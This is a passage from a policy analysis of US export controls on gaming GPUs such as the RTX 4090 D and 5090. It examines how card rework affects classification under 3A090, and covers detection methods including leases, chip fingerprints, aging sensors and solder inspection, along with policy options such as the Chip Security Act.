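The 0.1 percent in the first row is the false alarm rate, and it is too high for a design that permanently disables a chip after a failed check. PowerCATS, an earlier scheme that sends its signals over power lines, does this by erasing the chip's key. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied this rule to their low-latency results, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, a failed check only pauses the chip until it passes another.

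To catch attackers who fail only some of the checks, the verifier flags a chip after nine failures in 1,000 checks. This rule caught all 20 simulated chips at 100 km, after a median of 374 checks, and 14 of 20 at 50 km. It flagged no honest chips. An honest chip has an estimated one-in-a-million chance of reaching that threshold, so false flags would be rare even among 100,000 chips.

These are good results for a simulation, but each simulated cell served one chip, with a clear line of sight to the antenna and no other traffic. The simulation left out the check against the carrier's records, as well as two features that should make the radio faster. A real data center is full of metal racks, and one cell might have to serve thousands of GPUs.

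The proposal would be very effective against rework if the package resisted tampering, because the GPU wouldn't run without a lease even if a workshop built a perfect new board for it. But Chinese regulators say they fear this kind of control, in which an American chip stops when someone elsewhere withholds permission. An outage of the 5G cell that lasted longer than a lease would also halt every GPU in an honest data center. The proposal excludes gaming cards in homes, so it wouldn't affect the main source of donor cards.

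### Fingerprints and signs of wear

Engineers who look for counterfeit electronics have a related problem, because recyclers take chips off scrapped boards and sell them as new. Some of the engineers' methods need no key from the maker.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives an identifier from small manufacturing differences between chips. One common type uses a block of memory cells that is switched on before any data is written to it. Slight mismatches between transistors push each cell toward 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern comes from the die, so rework doesn't remove it.

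Suppose a registry stores 256 of these bits for each chip. Two unrelated chips should differ in about 128 bits, give or take 8, while two readings of the same chip might differ in about 26 if a tenth of the cells are unstable. An inspector who accepts up to 64 differences would almost never reject the right chip, and would accept a wrong one less than once in 100 trillion comparisons. (This assumes the bits are independent, which real memory cells are only approximately.)

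Rajaraman and colleagues mention work by Tee and Happel that uses measurable chip variation in place of a stored identity. They note that such fingerprints can distinguish chips but can't locate them. The maker has to record each chip's pattern before the chip is sold and protect it like a key, since a computer could replay a copied pattern. These fingerprints are attractive for gaming cards because every die already has manufacturing variation, even if its maker never gave it a key. NVIDIA would still have to provide a trustworthy way to read that variation.

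Aging sensors measure how much a chip has been used rather than identify it. Transistors slow down slightly with use. A sensor can compare two identical ring oscillators, which are small circuit loops that switch back and forth at a speed set by their transistors. One runs whenever the chip is on, and the other runs only during a test. Both are on the same die, so temperature affects them about equally, and a growing difference between their speeds indicates wear.

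This example uses assumed values, not measurements from NVIDIA chips. The busy oscillator slows by 2 percent in its first year, and the slowdown grows with the fifth root of time. In new chips, the two oscillators differ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An inspector who flags any chip with a slowdown above 1.5 percent will wrongly flag about one new chip in 740.

| Time in use | Average slowdown | Used chips flagged |
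|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2% | 29% |
| 1 year | 2.0% | 84% |
| 4 years | 2.6% | 99% |

If the maker had recorded the starting difference for each chip, the inspector could subtract it and detect shorter periods of use. But the inspector can't identify rework from wear alone. An RTX 5090 that goes straight from its box to a workshop has almost new silicon, and a well-used GPU may still be on its first board. The sensor is more useful when combined with the log of running time that some boards keep. If a GPU showed four years of wear and its board had run for only a month, that would be good evidence that the GPU had been moved from another board.

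### Looking at the solder

Inspecting the solder joints requires no preparation by the maker, so it works on cards already sold. An X-ray can reveal solder balls that have merged, moved out of line or trapped large bubbles. An X-ray fluorescence analyzer identifies the metals in solder. Lead under a recent gaming GPU would suggest a repair, since the original factory almost certainly used lead-free solder. An acoustic scanner can find package layers that steam has forced apart.

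All of these checks work best against careless rework. A rework line that uses fresh lead-free solder, a new board and a proper oven can produce joints much like those of a new card. The extra heating thickens the brittle layer where solder meets copper, but a laboratory usually has to cut through the joint to measure that layer, which ruins the card.

If rework were rare, even a good test would flag many untouched cards. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cards have been reworked, and an X-ray test catches 90 percent of them but flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 18 reworked cards and 49 untouched ones. At five minutes a card, the scans would take about 83 hours, and someone would then have to examine all 67 flagged cards.

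An inspector can usually identify a converted gaming card more quickly without X-rays, by taking off the cooler and seeing an RTX 5090 GPU on a board that no official partner made. X-rays matter more when a package has moved between two boards of the same official model, as probably happened with the university's A100. The board then looks right, and only the solder joints might show that the package was moved, but a smuggler and a legitimate repair shop would leave the same marks on them.

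## What rework means for export controls on consumer chips

US export rules classify a graphics card mainly by the chip on it, so moving that chip to another board usually doesn't change its legal status. Cards like the RTX 4090 D are harder to classify. NVIDIA could sell them in China because it made them for gaming, but a workshop can turn one into a server card without making the chip faster.

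### The entries for chips and cards

On BIS's list of controlled goods, entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them. A graphics card is an assembly, so an RTX 5090 falls under 4A090 because its GPU falls under 3A090. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the agency's guidance on the most powerful chips also covers products containing them.

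The full text of 3A090 is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). 3A090 relies on two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

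| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

One large exemption takes a chip outside both parts of the entry if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The exemption carries over to 4A090, so a card built around an exempt chip is exempt too.

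Exporters need a license to send controlled chips to China. Since November 2023, they have also needed one to send them to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. A Chinese workshop therefore can't avoid the rule by having a branch in Singapore buy its RTX 5090s.

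### How the four cards rate

NVIDIA advertises its gaming cards with a single figure for AI speed, which counts 8-bit operations for the RTX 40 series and 4-bit operations for the RTX 50 series. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut, so the advertised figure must be halved before it is multiplied by the bit length.

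| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised operations per second, trillions | 1,321 | 1,177 | 3,352 | 2,375 |
| Bit length | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| TPP | 5,284 | 4,708 | 6,704 | 4,750 |
| Compared with 4,800 | 10% above | 2% below | 40% above | 1% below |
| Die area, mm² | 608.5 | 608.5 | about 750 | about 750 |
| Performance density | 8.7 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
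| Sold for gaming | Controlled | Exempt | Controlled | Exempt |
| Sold for data centers | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

BIS calculates TPP from whichever mode gives the highest result. For the RTX 4090, that is the less accurate 16-bit mode, which runs at 330 trillion operations per second and gives a TPP of 5,280. The card's usual 16-bit speed of 165 trillion operations per second would give a TPP of only 2,640, but that is its speed in the more accurate mode, which NVIDIA slows on gaming cards.

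Total processing performance (TPP) overstates how good gaming cards are for training. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. An RTX 4090 has a third of that, but only a sixth of the H100's speed in the mode that training usually needs.

NVIDIA clearly designed both D cards around the 4,800 limit but slowed them in different ways. The RTX 4090 D has fewer working processor blocks than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 D has as many as the RTX 5090, and NVIDIA limits its AI speed by other means.

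### The data-center test

Both D cards are dense enough to fall under 3A090.a if NVIDIA sold them for data centers. The L40 uses the same die as the RTX 4090 D and is rated at 181 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of 4.8. It falls under 3A090.b because NVIDIA sells it for data centers. The RTX 4090 D has a TPP more than 60 percent higher but is exempt because NVIDIA doesn't sell it for data centers.

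The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), a US trade group, argued that if a gaming chip below 4,800 is harmless enough to sell freely, BIS has no logical reason to treat a data-center chip below 4,800 more strictly because of its density. The association wanted looser rules for the data-center chip. A regulator worried about rework could agree that the two chips should be treated alike, but tighten the rules for the gaming chip instead.

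BIS's best reason for treating consumer chips differently from data-center chips is that gaming cards are harder to use in data centers. They are thick, have no fast link to other cards and come with a license that forbids data-center use, so a card sold for gaming was once likely to stay in a gaming PC. A conversion workshop removes the most important obstacle by making the card thin enough to fit in a server.

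### The exception for powerful gaming cards

A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more can still be eligible for export to China under License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which replaces a license application with a notification. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the exception in 2023 and described a requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips" that would make shipments more visible.

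Under the exception described in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), the exporter reports the chip's TPP and density, the quantity and value of the shipment, everyone involved and the expected use. It also attaches a data sheet or similar document showing whether the chip is for data centers or consumers. Within 25 days, BIS either confirms the exception or requires a license application. BIS can refuse the exception because of the buyer or the number of chips, even if the chip itself qualifies.

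Each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. This makes the exception almost useless for retail sales, since gaming cards normally pass through distributors to thousands of buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the exception "effectively a new license requirement" and asked BIS to approve shipments in bulk and collect reports afterward.

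BIS generally keeps licensing information confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever licensed an RTX 4090 or 5090 for export. But NVIDIA made slower versions, which suggests it didn't expect to sell the full cards under license.

### Rebuilding a card that was already banned

An RTX 5090's GPU has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704 on any board, so it remains restricted if someone moves it to a server card or doubles its memory. The rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a card may need a license even if it never left China.

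Rework has one legal effect, which is that it may make a card ineligible for License Exception NAC. The exception covers a powerful chip only if the chip isn't designed or marketed for data centers, and a two-slot blower card sold for AI would have trouble meeting that condition. If the card didn't meet it, the workshop would need an ordinary license to sell it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for license applications covering transfers within China.

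The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to clarify that repairing or storing an authorized item at another location doesn't count as a new end use. This clarification could help a shop that puts a GPU back in the same customer's card, but not a workshop that turns a gaming card into part of an AI server, because the workshop changes what the card is used for.

### Rebuilding an exempt card

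The RTX 4090 D is a harder case because its exemption depends on its purpose, which the workshop changes. 3A090 doesn't specify whose design or marketing determines that purpose.

If NVIDIA's marketing counts, the GPU and any card built around it remain exempt, because the workshop hasn't designed or altered a chip. BIS's request for a data sheet with NAC notifications fits this reading, since a data sheet usually comes from the chip's maker. If the workshop's marketing counts, the rebuilt card is a data-center product with a performance density of 7.7, so it falls under 3A090.a and 4A090.a. A seller would then need a license to transfer it to another company, even within China. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the first is closer to its wording, which classifies chips.

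Whether a rebuilt card counts as a controlled product would hardly matter to a workshop in Shenzhen that buys and sells the cards locally, because US officials would have no record of either sale. It could matter a great deal to an exporter. Under BIS's guidance, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, a seller who sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions and can't escape this duty by avoiding information. If the rebuilt card is controlled, a distributor who sends 5,000 RTX 4090 D cards to a known conversion workshop has good reason to worry. If it isn't, the sale is probably lawful, unless another rule applies, such as the restrictions on particular companies or on supercomputers.

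Raising the RTX 4090 D's clock speed by 2 percent would also bring its calculated TPP to about 4,800, the control limit. BIS presumes that the correct speed for the calculation is the highest one the manufacturer advertises, so overclocking by a user probably doesn't change the card's classification. But a workshop that advertised its own card at the higher speed might count as a manufacturer for this purpose.

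### Removing the chip before export

Sending only the GPU from a stripped RTX 5090 to China still requires a license, because 3A090 covers integrated circuits like this one. The NAC exception is unlikely to help because the sender would have to name the end user and expected use, and a GPU with no board is plainly going to someone who will build a card.

An RTX 4090 D GPU removed from its card, by contrast, should still be exempt. NVIDIA permanently turned off some of its processor blocks, so the chip itself has a lower TPP. The marking on the die would let a customs officer tell it apart from a standard RTX 4090 GPU.

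The case of the RTX 5090 D is less clear. Peddie writes in *Second best not good enough, says China* that NVIDIA locked the AI speed of its successor, the RTX 5090 D V2, in firmware. If the original RTX 5090 D is limited in the same way, and if the limit depends on anything that stays with the old board, the bare GPU could in theory regain the full RTX 5090's TPP of 6,704. BIS defines TPP by the "maximum value theoretically possible" but assumes that the maker's claim is correct. If a chip can be separated from its limit, BIS would have to decide which of the two matters. No known account of conversion workshops describes anyone removing the limit.

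### What the formula leaves out

Adding memory doesn't change a card's TPP, so an RTX 4090 D rebuilt with 48 GB still has a TPP of 4,708, although it can run much larger models. The TPP formula also leaves out memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips.

NVIDIA's H20 exposed this weakness in 2023. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 2,370, so it stayed below the control's threshold of 2,400 even though NVIDIA sold it for data centers. The H20 has only half the TPP of an RTX 4090 D, but its 96 GB of memory runs at 4 TB/s, about four times as fast as the gaming card's, which helps it run large models.

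The United States responded by restricting exports based on memory bandwidth. In April 2025, NVIDIA told its investors that the government now required an export license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had notified the company directly instead of rewriting 3A090, the export control entry for advanced chips.

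Memory bandwidth then appeared in a published rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which ended the presumption of denial for some exports to China. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200 meets both limits. The RTX 5090, which smugglers buy one at a time on Craigslist, also qualifies for this review on performance alone. Its TPP is 6,704 and its bandwidth is about 1,800 GB/s, both well below the limits.

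The other conditions make a license for gaming cards unlikely. The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order, which would be hard for a card in short supply. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States, and the lenient review covers only exports from there. NVIDIA's partners assemble many RTX 5090s in China, so they would have to ship the cards to the United States for testing and then back to China.

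### China's own block

NVIDIA also reduced the memory on its gaming card for China. The RTX 5090 D V2 has 24 GB instead of 32 GB, and a narrower memory bus. That is twelve 2 GB memory chips instead of sixteen, which cuts bandwidth by a quarter, to about 1.3 TB/s, if each chip runs at the same speed. Peddie attributes the changes to US export controls. However, the published text of 3A090 has no memory limit for a gaming chip, and even the original RTX 5090 D had less than half the H20's bandwidth. If the US government did require the cut, it probably did so through an unpublished instruction to NVIDIA.

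Rework could undo the V2's reduction in memory capacity but might not undo its reduction in bandwidth. A workshop could double the capacity to 48 GB with a clamshell board. Restoring the bandwidth would require the four missing memory controllers, which a new board couldn't bring back if NVIDIA disabled them in the silicon. This is a deduction from how the cards work, since nobody has documented a converted V2.

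In May 2026 Chinese customs officials told card makers and logistics companies that the V2 card would not receive import approval, according to the Hong Kong site HKEPC, whose report Peddie relays. Card makers confirmed the notices but had no explanation, and NVIDIA had made no public statement. Some analysts thought Beijing objected to Chinese customers paying flagship prices for a reduced product.

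Peddie overstates the case when he calls the block incoherent on the grounds that the card was already useless for serious AI work. A 24 GB card can run a compressed 30B model, and if the V2 kept the RTX 5090 D's AI speed, its TPP was only 1 percent below the US limit. China had also been discouraging purchases of the H20, so a wish to reduce dependence on NVIDIA is at least as plausible a motive for the block as offended pride.

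The block removes a legal source of donor cards. Workshops can still use older D cards, smuggled RTX 5090s and the RTX 5080, which has a TPP of about 3,600 and, according to Peddie, is still on sale in China. He also mentions illegal offers of the full RTX 5090 at 91,999 yuan. He converts this to $578, which must be a mistake, since it is close to $13,000. That price gives smugglers a strong reason to keep supplying the card, whatever either government thinks of the V2.

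### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of detecting diverted chips. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Indiana senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate would add the act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The act hadn't become law by mid-November, when *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

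The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered products that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a product has been illegally diverted, but it needn't be a tracking device. The draft lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks based on reply delays, and Commerce could accept other methods.

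As introduced, the act defined the products it covered by their control list entries, including 3A090 and 4A090. That definition would cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, even though both are gaming cards, and exclude the exempt D cards. Negotiators can still change the definition, so whether the act covers gaming cards depends on the final wording.

Even the broad definition would do little about the donor cards that workshops use. The requirement applies to products sold abroad, so a shop in California could sell an RTX 5090 without any mechanism, and a smuggler could buy it there. NVIDIA might put the mechanism in every GPU to avoid making two versions, but it could also satisfy Commerce with audits or certifications. Audits make sense for a data center in Malaysia but not for a gaming card in a home there, and the act's wording, "to the maximum extent practicable", would allow Commerce to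 require very little for such cards.

CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports and catch more smugglers. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let many chips leak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) contrasts the association's position with NVIDIA's private assurance to Representative Bill Foster. He remembers the reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" but got nothing in writing.

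Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues instead that the requirements are too lenient, because the deadlines are too long and "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would give a company time to prepare. The objection to audits is a good one, given the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case.

### BIS's request for ideas in 2023

BIS considered a different kind of safeguard when it wrote the current thresholds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers. Chips with such a limit could then be exempt. The request covered all chips under 3A090 and products under 4A090, but did not mention gaming cards by name.

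BIS gave the example of a product containing up to 256 AI accelerators. The accelerators could communicate freely with one another, but their traffic with anything outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would recognize the others by a cryptographic signature, with the private key stored in tamper-proof silicon. A customer could train small and medium models on the product but couldn't combine many such products to train a very large model. BIS asked how hard a limit like this would be to circumvent, what it would cost and whether anyone would buy the product.

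In its reply, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign customers would avoid American chips if they feared surveillance by the US government. It also doubted that anyone could track semiconductors when the industry ships more than a trillion a year. The first objection is serious, and Chinese regulators later voiced suspicions about American chips that support it. The second is irrelevant because nearly all of those chips are far too weak to fall under 3A090.

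In the same document, BIS asked for a more precise definition of chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers. The association proposed defining a data center as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through complex networks, computing and storage. It also proposed an exemption, which would have covered the RTX 4090, for any chip that shops sell from stock to the general public and that users can install themselves. It argued that governments can't effectively control such goods.

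BIS adopted neither idea in the February 2025 text of 3A090. The entry still uses the phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has no exemption for chips that can't work in large clusters.

### Controlling chips by capability alone

The simplest answer to rework would be to drop the exemption for gaming products. A workshop can change a card's form and market but not its chip, so BIS would consider only the chip. The RTX 4090 D and 5090 D would need licenses, and nobody would have to decide whose marketing determines a card's status.

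But the existing thresholds would then catch many ordinary cards. The RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a TPP of just under 2,000 on a die of about 263 square millimeters. Its performance density of 7.5 would put it in 3A090.a. Workshops have little use for a card with 12 GB of memory, so requiring export licenses for it would burden buyers and BIS for almost no benefit.

BIS could avoid this by controlling gaming chips only above a TPP of, say, 4,000, which would cover both D cards but not the RTX 5080. NVIDIA would presumably respond with a card rated at 3,950, which would be 16 percent slower than an RTX 4090 D and just as easy to convert. The Semiconductor Industry Association objects more broadly that controls on weaker chips enlarge the market for Chinese competitors, who can then afford to develop better ones. The association represents companies that profit from exports, but its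 argument is reasonable for gaming cards, because a Chinese maker needs only a product good enough for games.

A narrower change would specify that a card's present design and marketing count, whoever is responsible for them. This would settle the status of a rebuilt RTX 4090 D without affecting anyone who buys the card for games. It would mostly deter exporters, overseas resellers and Chinese companies that also do business abroad, and would have little effect on workshops that sell only within China.

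### Counting memory

Rahman proposes that governments count memory as well as computing speed when deciding which clusters must register. The same reasoning applies to converted cards, because memory limits the size of the model that a small group of chips can train or run. Rahman examines a registration limit of 16 H100s, and 47 RTX 4090s fall just below it when measured by TPP. If converted to 48 GB each, those 4090s would have 2.3 TB of memory, compared with 1.3 TB for the 16 H100s.

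Memory capacity is a poor basis for controlling a single card at the border, because a card can leave the factory with 24 GB and have 48 GB a month later. BIS could instead count the most memory that a GPU's controllers can support, but that limit would rise whenever a memory maker introduced a larger chip. Bandwidth is a better measure because the number of controllers is fixed. BIS already uses it for license reviews.

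Bandwidth limits also affect gamers. Games read images and geometry from the card's memory, so a card with a quarter less bandwidth may run demanding games more slowly. Whatever the reason for the V2, Chinese gamers would have had to accept its lower bandwidth.

### Reporting large purchases

In the fall of 2026, the US electronics chain Micro Center started asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a declaration that they wouldn't export the card, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The practice follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but no federal rule appears to require it. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) traces the story to a Reddit user who had bought a complete PC with the card in it, so it is unclear how consistently the stores ask.

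An honest buyer gives up a few minutes and some privacy to fill out the form. If American shops sold 400,000 RTX 5090s a year and each form took five minutes, customers would spend about 33,000 hours a year on the forms. A smuggler can lie, but a signed false statement would help a prosecutor prove that the smuggler knew the rule. Someone who buys one card from each of ten shops will look like ten ordinary customers unless the shops share their records, and private sales on Craigslist leave no record.

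A duty to report only large orders would be cheaper and less intrusive, since hardly any gamers buy twenty RTX 5090s in a month. It might have drawn attention to a dealer on the scale of Earthmade. BIS has already published a list of warning signs for diversion that sellers could use. But small system builders, universities and film studios also buy cards by the dozen, so someone would have to sort the suspicious orders from the rest, and BIS has little capacity for that. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough.

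### Limiting clusters in hardware

The least disruptive option for gamers would be to limit how well cards work together. Almost all of them use one card, so a chip that couldn't be used in a large group would serve them just as well. BIS's 2023 example would need adapting, but a gaming GPU could in principle restrict the data it exchanges with other GPUs.

NVIDIA already imposes this restriction in its driver, but the Tsinghua team that trained Puro-2B modified the driver to remove it. A useful limit would have to be built into the chip, where it would also remain in place if the GPU were moved to a new board. Even then, it would be hard for the GPU to distinguish forbidden traffic from a game loading its scenery, since both arrive through the same slot.

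The limit also wouldn't prevent two of the main uses for converted cards. Cards that each run their own copy of a model for customers don't need to communicate, and training needs less communication than it used to. Rahman points to methods that could in theory train large models over connections of less than 100 megabits a second; the 1 GB/s in BIS's example is eighty times as fast. Rahman estimates that training this way costs about three times as much as in a single data center, so a hardware limit would still raise the cost of large training runs, but it wouldn't prevent them. It also couldn't affect the millions of cards already sold.

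### Concentrating on large accelerators

BIS could instead accept that some gaming cards will leak and focus its limited staff on data-center accelerators. The case for this depends on how much computing power the converted cards provide. At the rough estimate above of 75,000 RTX 5090s a year, they would equal about 16,000 H100s in the more accurate 16-bit arithmetic, or about 32,000 by TPP. If smugglers brought 225,000 advanced AI chips into China each year (half the two-year estimate that Tavenner cites), each roughly as fast as an H100, the converted cards would add 7 to 14 percent to the smuggled computing power. They would add less for training large models because the links between cards are slow.

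The United States has also become willing to sell China better chips. A single approved order for 16,000 H200s would provide as much 16-bit computing power as a year of conversions, with more memory and far faster links. It would be odd to spend heavily on stopping individual RTX 5090s while licensing H200s by the thousand. A defender of strict controls could answer that licensed H200s, unlike smuggled gaming cards, come with conditions on who may use them.

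The drawbacks of leaving gaming cards alone could grow. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam 2026) reports that BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting around the hardware controls by using AI servers in other countries over the internet. If the rule works, companies that had been renting accelerators abroad will look for hardware at home, and converted cards will be among the easiest to find. Each generation of gaming card is also faster than the last. The RTX 5090 has a TPP 27 percent higher than the RTX 4090's and, before any modification, a third more memory.
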